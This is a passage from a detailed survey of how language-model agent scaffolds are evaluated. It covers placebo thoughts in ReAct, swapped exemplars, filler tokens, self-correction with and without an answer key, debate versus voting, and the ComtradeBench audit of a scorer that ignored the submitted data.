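The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games per condition, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60, ten of each type, to save money. A standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a rough idea of what 60 games can establish. It divides the observed gap by the standard error that the gap would have if both prompts were equally good:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p) × 2/60)

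Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average. By convention, a z above about 2 or below about −2 counts as statistically significant.

- **GPT-4** went from 14 wins to 22. The average rate is 0.30, the standard error is 0.084, and z = 0.133/0.084 ≈ 1.6. If the prompts were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine.
- **Claude 3 Opus** went from 34 wins to 18. The average rate is 0.43, the standard error is 0.090, and z = −0.267/0.090 ≈ −2.9. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 300.

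GPT-4's rise could therefore be due to chance, but Claude's fall probably isn't. The calculation treats the two sets of games as independent samples, although each model presumably played the same 60 games under both prompts. A paired test, which counts the games whose result changed, would be better but needs the result of every game. Claude's fall would still be significant in the least favourable case, where it lost all 34 games it had won before and won 18 it had lost (P ≈ 0.04). The evidence for GPT-4's rise could be stronger or weaker under a paired test, depending on how many games changed.

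The claim that a placebo works about as well as real thoughts fails for the model with the highest base score. It is also less well supported than it looks for the GPT-3.5 models. Their scores changed by only 2.4 and −3.7 points, but the 95% intervals extend about 11 or 12 points either side, so the placebo could have lowered one model's score by 8 points and the other's by 15. The interval for GPT-3.5-Turbo may be even wider, because several of its scores, including 1.6% and 46.6%, match a whole number of wins out of 60 but not out of 134.

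The placebo phrase itself more likely caused Claude's fall than the loss of the reasoning in the exemplars, perhaps because Claude copied the phrase and wasted turns. With the exemplars without thoughts, Claude won 32 of 60 games, almost as many as with ordinary ReAct and significantly more than with the placebo (P ≈ 0.01). If Claude had depended on the reasoning, removing it should have hurt as much as replacing it. The exemplars without thoughts were an imperfect control, though, because they also contained added failures, which may have taught the models something about recovering from errors.

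The phrase was also a questionable placebo. Prompt writers use it because they believe it improves answers, so it may have helped the GPT models while it hindered Claude. It is much shorter than some of the thoughts it replaced. Claude's extra instruction, to be concise and always start with an action, may also have discouraged it from writing thoughts in any condition. When the team gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same instruction, its success rate fell to 1%.

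A larger problem with the re-examination is that ordinary ReAct hardly worked. Yao and colleagues had reported 78.4% for an older GPT-3 model, using the prompts that had worked best with PaLM. In the re-examination, GPT-4 scored 23.3% with ReAct exemplars and 50% with no thoughts, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Because the thoughts weren't helping in this setup, replacing them cannot show why they helped in another. Verma and colleagues have good evidence that these four models, prompted in this way, did not need the thoughts, but much weaker evidence about the 26-point gain with PaLM, which they did not test.

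The action immediately after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These rates are consistent with the view that the thoughts guided the models poorly, but a comparison with the rate of invalid actions elsewhere in the games would provide much stronger evidence.

### What the swapped exemplars removed

Swapping both exemplars reduced every model's score to single digits, an effect large enough to see without a significance test. How to interpret it is less clear. Verma and colleagues argue that a model able to reason should cope with the swap, because the six task types take place in the same household and share most of their actions.

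The prompt contains no list of commands. It contains only an instruction to interact with a household to solve a task, the exemplars, and the new task. When the new task was to heat something, the swapped exemplars showed a player putting objects away without heating them, so the model had to guess the form of the heating command. Cooling tasks came with exemplars about moving two objects, which don't show the cooling command either. A person who had never seen the game might also fail these tasks, even if they could reason well about household tasks.

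The results with one swapped exemplar support this explanation for Claude 3 Opus. It scored 60% with one matching exemplar and one from another task type, as high as with any other prompt. It scored 50% with six exemplars, one for each task type, so a single demonstration of the right commands seems to have been enough.

Missing commands cannot fully explain the weaker models' results. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 44.7% to 17.9% when only one exemplar was wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave it exemplars of putting one object away and asked it to put away two. Its success rate dropped from 52% to 9%, even though those exemplars contain every command the task needs. When the exemplars showed heating an object and the task was only to move one, its success rate fell from 18% to zero. The model seems to follow the sequence of steps in its exemplars, as Verma and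 colleagues suppose.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations with a further control that keeps the swapped exemplars and adds a plain list of the game's commands. If scores recovered, the original exemplars had helped mostly by showing the command format. If scores stayed low, the model needed to see the solution to a similar task.

The renamed exemplars also contain a word-replacement error. In the exemplar that the paper prints, replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" also changed the word "open", so the player types "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". Replacing "pot" similarly turned potatoes into "saucepanatoes". A model that copied the garbled command could never open a fridge or a cupboard. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus still scored close to their base rates, so the low scores of the other two models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop from 27.6% to 1.6%, may reflect how literally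 they copied the error rather than a failure to understand synonyms.

Sewon Min and colleagues had already separated format from content in a simpler setting in 2022. They gave models exemplars of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points. The models gained more from seeing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout of an answer than from correct labels. Random labels are a useful control for any scaffold whose builder believes the model learns a skill from its exemplars. They work less well in a game like AlfWorld, where a random command would fail.

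Claude 3 Opus scored 6.6% with swapped exemplars and 56.6% with matching ones, so a test that used only swapped exemplars would have understated what the model can do. The higher figure is the relevant one for an upper bound on capability, since someone who knows the task could write two matching exemplars in perhaps an hour.

### Filler text that helps or harms

A more direct test of whether a model benefits from the content of its reasoning is to replace that reasoning with meaningless text, such as a row of dots. The dots could still help, because a model does additional computation for every token it reads or writes, and it can use the computation done after the question to work on the answer.

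In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's written reasoning with dots of similar length. The model did no better than when it answered immediately, so dots were a reasonable placebo for that model, and any gain from real reasoning had to come from its content. But dots can help some models. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, and the models learned to use dots to solve problems they could not solve otherwise. They needed specially designed training data to learn this, which suggested that ordinary models would not pick it up.

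Newer models apparently benefit from filler. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found in late 2025 that commercial frontier models answer hard questions more accurately after filler, and that the gain grows smoothly with the filler's length. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports the same pattern in models with downloadable weights. On problems that require solving a system of equations, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 28.7% when it answered at once. It scored 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25, though these two figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which it followed the instruction to write filler. Filler placed before the question gave no gain on the tasks tested, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra tokens to work on the problem.

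Other results depend heavily on the model and the filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested spaces, full stops, dashes and similar characters as filler on multiple-choice questions. Scores rose by up to 12.4 percentage points, with generally larger gains for smaller models. But more than 64 copies of a padding symbol sharply lowered the scores of all but one model.

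Filler words can do even more harm. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared 17 types of filler on multiplication problems with ten exemplars in the prompt. Names of animals, fruits or colours cut one model's accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped giving its answers in the exemplars' short format. On a separate arithmetic test, no filler affected the same model's performance.

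These results mean that an experimenter who reports only the difference between real thoughts and filler could understate or overstate the value of the thoughts, depending on the filler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 40% with no thoughts, 46% with dots and 50% with real thoughts. The thoughts add 10 points in total, but only 4 beyond what extra calculation provides. If the experimenter used animal names instead of dots and the score fell to 5%, the thoughts would appear to add 45 points, but 35 of those would come from the harm done by the animal names.

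### Exemplars taken from the test

The scaffold that HAL withdrew had the greatest possible similarity between exemplars and test tasks, because it used test tasks as exemplars. It was a few-shot agent, meaning one whose prompt includes a few exemplars, from the official repository of tau-bench. Yao later developed tau-bench with other colleagues, and it is the source of the airline and retail customer-service tests mentioned earlier. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, October 2025), the paper that introduced HAL, first reported the overlap, which several papers from 2026 also mention.

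Kapoor and colleagues found the overlap only after they had paid for and finished the runs. They used Docent, a program in which a language model searches other models' logs for behaviour that a researcher describes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* places the affected file in the airline part of the test, but still advises caution about its own few-shot scores, which come from retail tasks.

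The leak would have been hard to spot from the scores. Liu reports results for nine models on the 41 airline test tasks that involve the database, both with the leaked exemplars and in a standard tool-calling scaffold without them. Five models did better with the leaked exemplars and four did worse. GPT-4.1 rose from 29% to 51%, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 38% to 22%. On average, the nine models scored only about 2 points higher with the leaked exemplars.

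That small average does not show that the leak was harmless. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, each model played the tasks only once or twice, and a leaked solution may help on its own task while distracting the model on others. A more informative test would keep the scaffold, replace the leaked exemplars with new ones of the same type and length, and score the leaked tasks separately from the rest. A drop confined to the leaked tasks would indicate copied answers, while a similar drop on all tasks would suggest that the new exemplars were worse. Before running anything, an evaluator can also search the prompt for text from the test set, which takes little time.

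## Self-correction, debate and tool use: gains that shrank under fairer comparison

In 2023 researchers proposed several scaffolds meant to improve a model's answers without retraining it. The model would criticise its own answer, argue with copies of itself, reflect on a failed attempt or use specialist software. Most reported gains were measured against a single answer from the model without a scaffold. But many of these scaffolds call the model several times per task, and some reveal when an answer is wrong. A compute-matched control gives a simple method as many attempts or tokens, or as much money, as the scaffold being tested.

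### What five calls are worth on their own

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks per attempt, and a scaffold that makes five calls per task solves 70%. The scaffold seems to add 30 points. Now give the bare model five independent attempts and a perfect checker, a program that recognises a correct answer whenever one appears. The model fails only if all five attempts fail:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

Plain retries beat the scaffold by 22 points. Without a checker, an evaluator can use majority voting and take the most common answer. If all the wrong answers to a question are the same, the right one needs at least three of the five votes, and voting scores only 32%, worse than a single attempt. If no two wrong answers match, voting scores about 71%. The value of five calls depends heavily on whether the evaluator can check which answers are right.

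Real attempts are correlated because the same model has the same knowledge and misunderstandings each time. It may also never solve some tasks, however many attempts it gets, as in the earlier example where half of the test's tasks were impossible. Applying the formula to an average success rate therefore overstates what retries achieve, so an evaluator has to run the control rather than calculate its result.

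### Self-correction with and without the answer key

In self-correction, the scaffold has the model answer a question, look for mistakes, and answer again with that review in the prompt. Geunwoo Kim and colleagues reported gains of about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and about 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced such gains to the stopping rule. The scaffold checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as one was right. This information about correctness is called oracle feedback, and a real user would not have it.

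The team ran the procedure for up to two rounds, with and without the key. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and test | One answer | Self-correction with the key | Self-correction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

On a multiple-choice test, using the answer key to reject wrong answers can raise the score substantially even if the replacements are random guesses. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Starting with GPT-3.5's answers and guessing among the remaining options each time the key rejected one would give 87.9% accuracy after two corrections. GPT-3.5's reviews of its own work raised its accuracy to 89.7%.

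Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses a formula that explains why the key matters:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Using the answer key sets h to zero, so the score can't fall. Without the key, a model that starts at 90% gains accuracy only if r is more than nine times h.

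Huang and colleagues found another unfair advantage in a test where the model had to write a passage using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that every concept had to appear; only the feedback did. The original experimenters reported that self-correction raised coverage from 44% to 67%. In a rerun with a version of GPT-3.5, it rose from 53% to 61%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single answer covered 82% of the concepts, and self-correction reduced that to 75%. The gain had come from describing the task more fully, which can happen by accident when two prompts are written for the same task, so a fair comparison needs to match the task instructions as well as the number of calls.

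### Debate against voting

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds. Yilun Du and colleagues had reported significant gains from this method in 2023. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts, three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate, on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of 100. They compared it with voting among independent answers:

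| Responses per question | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate did improve on a single answer, which scored 76.7%. But the original comparison set debate against a vote among only three answers, one from each copy. When both methods used nine responses, voting scored 5 points higher, a gap too large to attribute to chance with this many questions.

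Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks and took a vote on their answers before the debate began. The debate started from those same answers and used more compute. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the average score was 72.1% for a single answer, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for voting. Voting's lead over debate here comes entirely from an arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and this form of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting stays ahead by about 2 points even without the arithmetic test. Debate therefore doesn't always lose to voting, but in these tests it used more compute and did no better overall.

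Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose each copy's belief is a set of weights, 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, and it gives the right answer 60% of the time. A copy that reads five answers from such copies, including its own, will on average see three right and two wrong. Adding these to its weights gives 9 and 6, which is still 60% for the right answer. Individual copies drift up or down, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. The argument's weak point is its assumption that copies only count answers. If a correct argument persuades better than an incorrect one, the expected belief in the right answer rises, and Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence.

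A placebo can test whether the content of the arguments in a debate matters. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. In the placebo condition, the copies read messages from a different question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones. Real debate scored 56.7% and placebo debate 55.0%, a difference of about four questions. Voting scored 58.1% with fewer tokens than debate. The interval for debate against voting runs from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better, so a small benefit remains possible. After debate, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, which matters if an evaluator treats agreement as a sign of confidence.

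Debate is more likely to help when each participant knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a task by splitting the evidence so that no copy of a small model could find the answer from its own part. A single copy with all the evidence scored 92.5%. Five copies with separate parts scored 18.2% after debating, above the 7.7% they scored by voting but below the 25% expected from guessing. The copies seldom shared all their evidence. This limit was found in only one small model, and a stronger one might pool evidence well.

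The same paper contains an audit of nine earlier studies of multi-agent systems. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the baseline was several independent answers. Most of the 53 were already small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so the proportion is weak evidence about multi-agent systems in general.

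### Coding agents against plain retries

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is a scaffold meant to help a model learn from its failures. For a programming task, the model writes code and up to six tests. If the code fails a test, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, GPT-4 scored 91.0% with Reflexion and 80.1% with a single answer. The comparison did not show what GPT-4 would have scored if it had simply tried again.

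Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper that preceded their HAL leaderboard, supplied that comparison. Their retry baseline calls the model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests in the problem description. A variant called warming also raises the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts. They also tested two more elaborate scaffolds, LDB, which steps through the code to find bugs, and LATS, which searches a tree of alternative solutions. The table gives averages over five runs with a 2024 version of GPT-4:

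| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

One problem is worth 0.6 points, so Reflexion solved only about three fewer problems than a single answer did, and the ranges of the five runs overlap. The 11-point gain doesn't appear in the table, though the table doesn't show that reflection does harm either. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, closer to the one in the original experiment, Reflexion scored 80.2%, a single answer 86.5% and warming 90.6%.

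The retries also show that attempts are strongly correlated. If attempts that fail 10.4% of the time were independent, five of them with a perfect checker would solve more than 99.9% of the problems, but retrying solved 92.0%. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and the loop ends if a wrong program passes the example tests. Shinn and colleagues had found an extreme case on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, where plain retries solved none of the questions the model had failed at first, even at a temperature of 0.7.

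The retry comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because Retry checks code against the problem's example tests while Reflexion uses tests that the model writes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends giving any outside checker to both sides of a comparison. The Reflexion paper contains an ablation closer to this, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. A single answer scored 60%, as did retries with self-written tests but no reflection, and the full method scored 68%. The eight-point gain is a difference of four problems, which is too few to settle whether reflection helps.

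Reflexion's best evidence comes from AlfWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments, where Shinn and colleagues did include a retry control. With reflection, GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. Without it, progress stopped at around the sixth trial, and the final gap was about 22 points. Part of that gain may come from remembering where things are in the house. In one published example, the model notes after a failed attempt which desk the lamp is on and goes straight there on its next attempt, while a model without memory has to search again. A further control could give the model a plain log of the failed attempt without the reflection. The team ran such a control on HotPotQA, and reflection added 8 points beyond the log, though they tested only 100 questions and used the answer key to decide when to retry. A gain from remembering the layout would still count towards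 an upper bound on capability, since an attacker's target also usually stays the same between attempts.

### Chemistry tools against the bare model

A tool changes what a model can do in a single step, so a gain from tools is less obviously due to extra attempts. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, which is GPT-4 with 18 tools, including literature search and programs that predict how molecules react. Expert chemists compared it with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks and strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder ones. But when GPT-4 did the grading, it rated plain GPT-4 higher, whose answers were more fluent and looked more complete but often contained errors.

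ChemCrow did have a bare-model control. What it lacked was a wide range of tasks, because most of the 14 were of a kind that calls for specialist software. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, built an improved agent with 29 tools and compared it with the same models without tools on 700 specialised problems and 386 general chemistry questions. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

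| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting molecular notation | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predicting reaction products | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| School and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

The gains on the first two tests are clear, but on the general questions, tools lowered the score in five of six comparisons. Some of these losses are small, and the school and college set has only 70 questions, but ChemCrow did even worse on all three general tests, with either model.

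Yu and colleagues asked a chemist to review the GPT-4o agent's mistakes. On the specialised problems, more than 99% of the mistakes came from the tools, typically a wrong prediction by a neural network. The model had usually picked the right tool and used it correctly. On the school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors partway through a solution. The researchers suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the problem.

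The gains on specialised tasks come largely from the tools, much as the planted-flaw pipeline's results came from its code. Running each tool without a language model would show how much the model adds beyond convenience. A person can switch the tools off when they get in the way, so testing only the agent with tools will underestimate what the model can do on general questions. The better of the scores with and without tools is more relevant to an upper bound on capability.

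### What holds for newer models

Some conclusions about GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4 have held up less well than others. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often check their work as they reason. Zhang cites two 2025 papers in which reinforcement learning taught models to verify and correct their own answers. In Zhang's tests of 29 open models, a second pass without outside feedback lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, gained 6.5 points on GSM8K on a second pass, correcting 48% of its wrong answers and changing 4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

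Some of these gains may reflect a poor first attempt. Llama 3.1 8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, the largest gain Zhang reports on that test. Choi and colleagues got 73.9% from the same model with a single answer per problem, on a sample of the same problems. For a reasoning model that Zhang also tested, the token limit cut off about half of the first attempts before the model had finished reasoning, so a second pass also gave it more tokens to reason with. The concepts test had the same fault, because its first prompt was incomplete.

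Self-correction works best when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. The values are hard to find but easy to check. One revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and spoiled no correct answers. On expert-level exam questions, the same model repaired 11% of its answers and spoiled 8.5%, a net gain too small to distinguish from chance.

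Stav and colleagues compared two calls with one on SAT, without a control that used the same number of calls. The retry formula gives a rough substitute. With two independent attempts and a perfect checker, Claude Haiku 4.5 would reach 94.0%, about the same as it did with revision. Actual retries would probably score lower because attempts are correlated. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, well above the formula's 57.3%, so revision apparently helped it more than a fresh attempt would have. Gemini 3 Pro rose only from 97% to 100%. The researchers suggest that strong models gain little from a separate revision because their first answers are already good, or because they correct themselves while reasoning.

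When a model checks itself inside one long response, the number of calls no longer measures how much computation it uses. *PACE* therefore compares tokens, as does *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). In the latter's tests of Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and a reasoning-trained version of Llama, a single model matched or beat the multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens.

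On a software benchmark, a simple scaffold scored almost as high as a complex one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* includes results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The model fixed 76.8% of them in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. It fixed 77.6%, or four more bugs, in OpenHands, which has many more features, including file editing and web browsing. The two results come from separate reports, and the settings may not match. The mini-SWE-agent run used extended reasoning, and with a medium setting the score was 74.4%.

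That near-tie does not extend to Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line. The survey found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own commercial scaffold, to 76.4% in Meta-Harness. These results are public submissions, which match the number of trials and the time limits but not the tokens. Meta-Harness fed the model a median of 755,000 tokens per trial, while Terminus 2, a simpler scaffold in which the same model scored 62.9%, used 79,000. Meta-Harness also ran out of time in 7.9% of trials, against 18.2% for Terminus 2. Better handling of long tasks or the larger token budget could explain its higher score, and running Terminus 2 with a comparable budget would help to tell them apart.

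### When a checker is fair

Oracle feedback is a flaw only if the real user would lack it. Huang and colleagues accept that good tests give a programmer a legitimate way to check code, and that models improve their code when they can see the results of running it. An attacker trying to break into a computer also learns quickly whether the attempt worked, so repeated sampling is reasonable in security tests such as Google's Project Naptime. Someone who asks a model for an obscure fact gets no such signal, and a novice in a laboratory may wait days for one. For an upper bound, an evaluator should allow retries and whatever feedback the attacker would have. To attribute a gain to the scaffold, the evaluator should give the bare model the same feedback and budget.

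A realistic checker also makes mistakes, and these can affect the score more than the rest of the scaffold does. Shinn and colleagues measured how often programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong. The rate was 1.4% on HumanEval, where Reflexion raised the score by 11 points. It was 16.3% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, where Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% for a single answer.

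## Two audits from 2026: a scaffold that did the task and one that changed the question

A faulty checker can also hide how much of a task the scaffold's code is doing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports both problems in its authors' own benchmark, ComtradeBench. A separate audit, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), measured how scaffolds affect scores on safety benchmarks. The largest drop in scores came from a scaffold that hid the answer options from some of its calls to the model.

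### A script with no model scored 96.8

ComtradeBench imitates an unreliable online service that supplies trade statistics. The agent must download every page of a set of records, retry after errors, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the clean records with a log of its work. In the original scaffold, code did nearly all of this, and the model only supplied a few details, such as which query to run.

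On the public leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100. A rule-based script with no language model averaged 96.8. In the same scaffold, GPT-5 averaged 93.2 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 89.3, both below the script. Scores were nearly the same on nine of the ten tasks but ranged over 79 points on the remaining task. A 79-point difference on one task shifts a ten-task average by about 8 points, roughly the gap between Claude and Llama.

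The script is a no-model control, in which the evaluator replaces the model with fixed rules, or with nothing, and measures how much of the score remains. In the planted-flaw experiment, Riegler and colleagues instead kept the model and switched off the handcrafted code.

A script's high score doesn't prove that the scaffold did the models' work. A programmer who knows a task well can often automate it, and a model that worked out the same steps unaided would still have shown some skill. A later run of seven models in the original scaffold is better evidence, because all seven made byte-for-byte identical submissions on each of the five versions of one task.

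The simplest no-model control is an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, because the tasks it passes require no change to the database and no particular answer. An agent that prints all the data passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. A model's score of 40% on the airline tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the model's score on the tasks that a do-nothing agent fails.

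### A scorer that ignored the data

ComtradeBench's original scorer awarded points in six categories but never compared the submitted records with the true ones. For "correctness", it checked whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had declared. For "robustness", it looked for retries in the agent's log.

The team tested the scorer on three prepared submissions with equally tidy logs:

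| Submission | Original scorer | Match with the true records |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 0.648 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| 2,345 correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

The empty and invented submissions are negative controls, which the scorer should not count as successes. The correct submission is a positive control, which tests whether the scorer can recognise success. The scorer passed the positive control and failed both negative ones. Correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398, so an agent would have scored higher by inventing its data than by describing good data wrongly.

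This fault seems to be uncommon. Of the nine benchmarks the team reviewed, only ComtradeBench graded form alone. Six mainly check outcomes, and one checks answers against a specification. The ninth, ToolBench, relies on a language model to grade without a reference answer. The team ran four of the scorers and classified the rest from their source code.

### Two repairs, separately and together

The team then built a scaffold that left every step to the model, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them. It also built a scorer that compares the submission with the true records:

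F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of submitted records that are correct, and recall is the share of the true records that the agent submitted. Seven models attempted five versions of a 25-record task in each scaffold, and both scorers graded every run. With the code in charge, the original scorer gave every model 0.987 and the new one gave every model 1.000. With the model in charge, the scores were:

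| Model | F1 | Original scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Replacing only the scorer left a seven-way tie, because the new scorer was correctly grading work done by the scaffold's code. Replacing only the scaffold spread the scores out, but misleadingly. Llama earned 0.523 without submitting a single correct record, while GPT-5 scored well below Sonnet although both had done the task perfectly. Only replacing both separated the models that could do the task from those that couldn't. Four models still tied at the top, so the task was too easy to rank them.

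A larger test used five tasks, with ten versions of each. Average F1 ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's zero understates what it could do, because it retrieved about 83% of the records when code turned the pages and wrote the file, but submitted none when it had to write them out itself. On another task, with 750 records, no model averaged more than 0.127. Writing out all the records would have taken about 40,000 tokens, but the limit was 6,000 or 12,000, depending on the model.

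GPT-4o's failures were also partly due to the interface. In a follow-up, it solved the 25-record task in 14 of 30 attempts. It began every attempt by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1, and the error message included a flag suggesting a retry. In the 14 successful attempts, it eventually tried page 1 and then removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up. Stating in the prompt that pages start at 1 would probably have raised its score a good deal, and an evaluator looking for an upper bound should do so.

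### The model has to make the decisions

The ownership condition requires the model to make the decisions that a benchmark claims to measure. If the scaffold makes them, the evaluator can either change the setup so that the model does, or report the score as the performance of the whole system. Relabelling the score is often enough for the upper-bound question, but attribution requires the model to make the decisions.

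Even when a scaffold leaves a decision to the model, a test can tell models apart by that decision only if their choices vary and affect the result. The Madrid team also tried a halfway scaffold in which code handled the pages and the model decided only whether to retry or skip after an error. Three models never chose to skip in 120 runs, and all three retrieved 83.2% of the records, so the test could not tell them apart. The team recommends running simple rules, such as "always retry", before testing any model. If different rules get the same score, the decision doesn't matter in that test.

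### How much the scaffold matters on tau-bench

The same team tested three models in all four scaffolds supplied with tau-bench. Its scorer had passed a check like the one that ComtradeBench's failed, giving zero to a run with a corrupted database entry. Out of the same 15 retail tasks, the models solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
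| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o solved ten tasks with tool-calling and six with ReAct, which is the shift of 0.267 mentioned earlier. It did better with tool-calling on six tasks and better with ReAct on two, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. When the team reran Sonnet with the tool-calling setup unchanged, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11.

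The team also calculated that the choice of scaffold explained 2.9% of the variation in results and the choice of model 0.8%. If the 180 runs were independent and neither choice mattered, chance alone would give about 1.7% for scaffold and 1.1% for model. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that scaffolds matter more than models.

Broader comparisons suggest that scaffolds matter less. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models is about five times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. The change in Sonnet's rerun, two of 15 tasks, is also 13%.

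Particular pairings of model and scaffold can still differ a lot. Zhang and colleagues list a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on a software benchmark when it moved from a public scaffold to its developer's own. Some gaps between scaffolds may also reflect how well each one was connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

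### A scaffold that dropped the answer options

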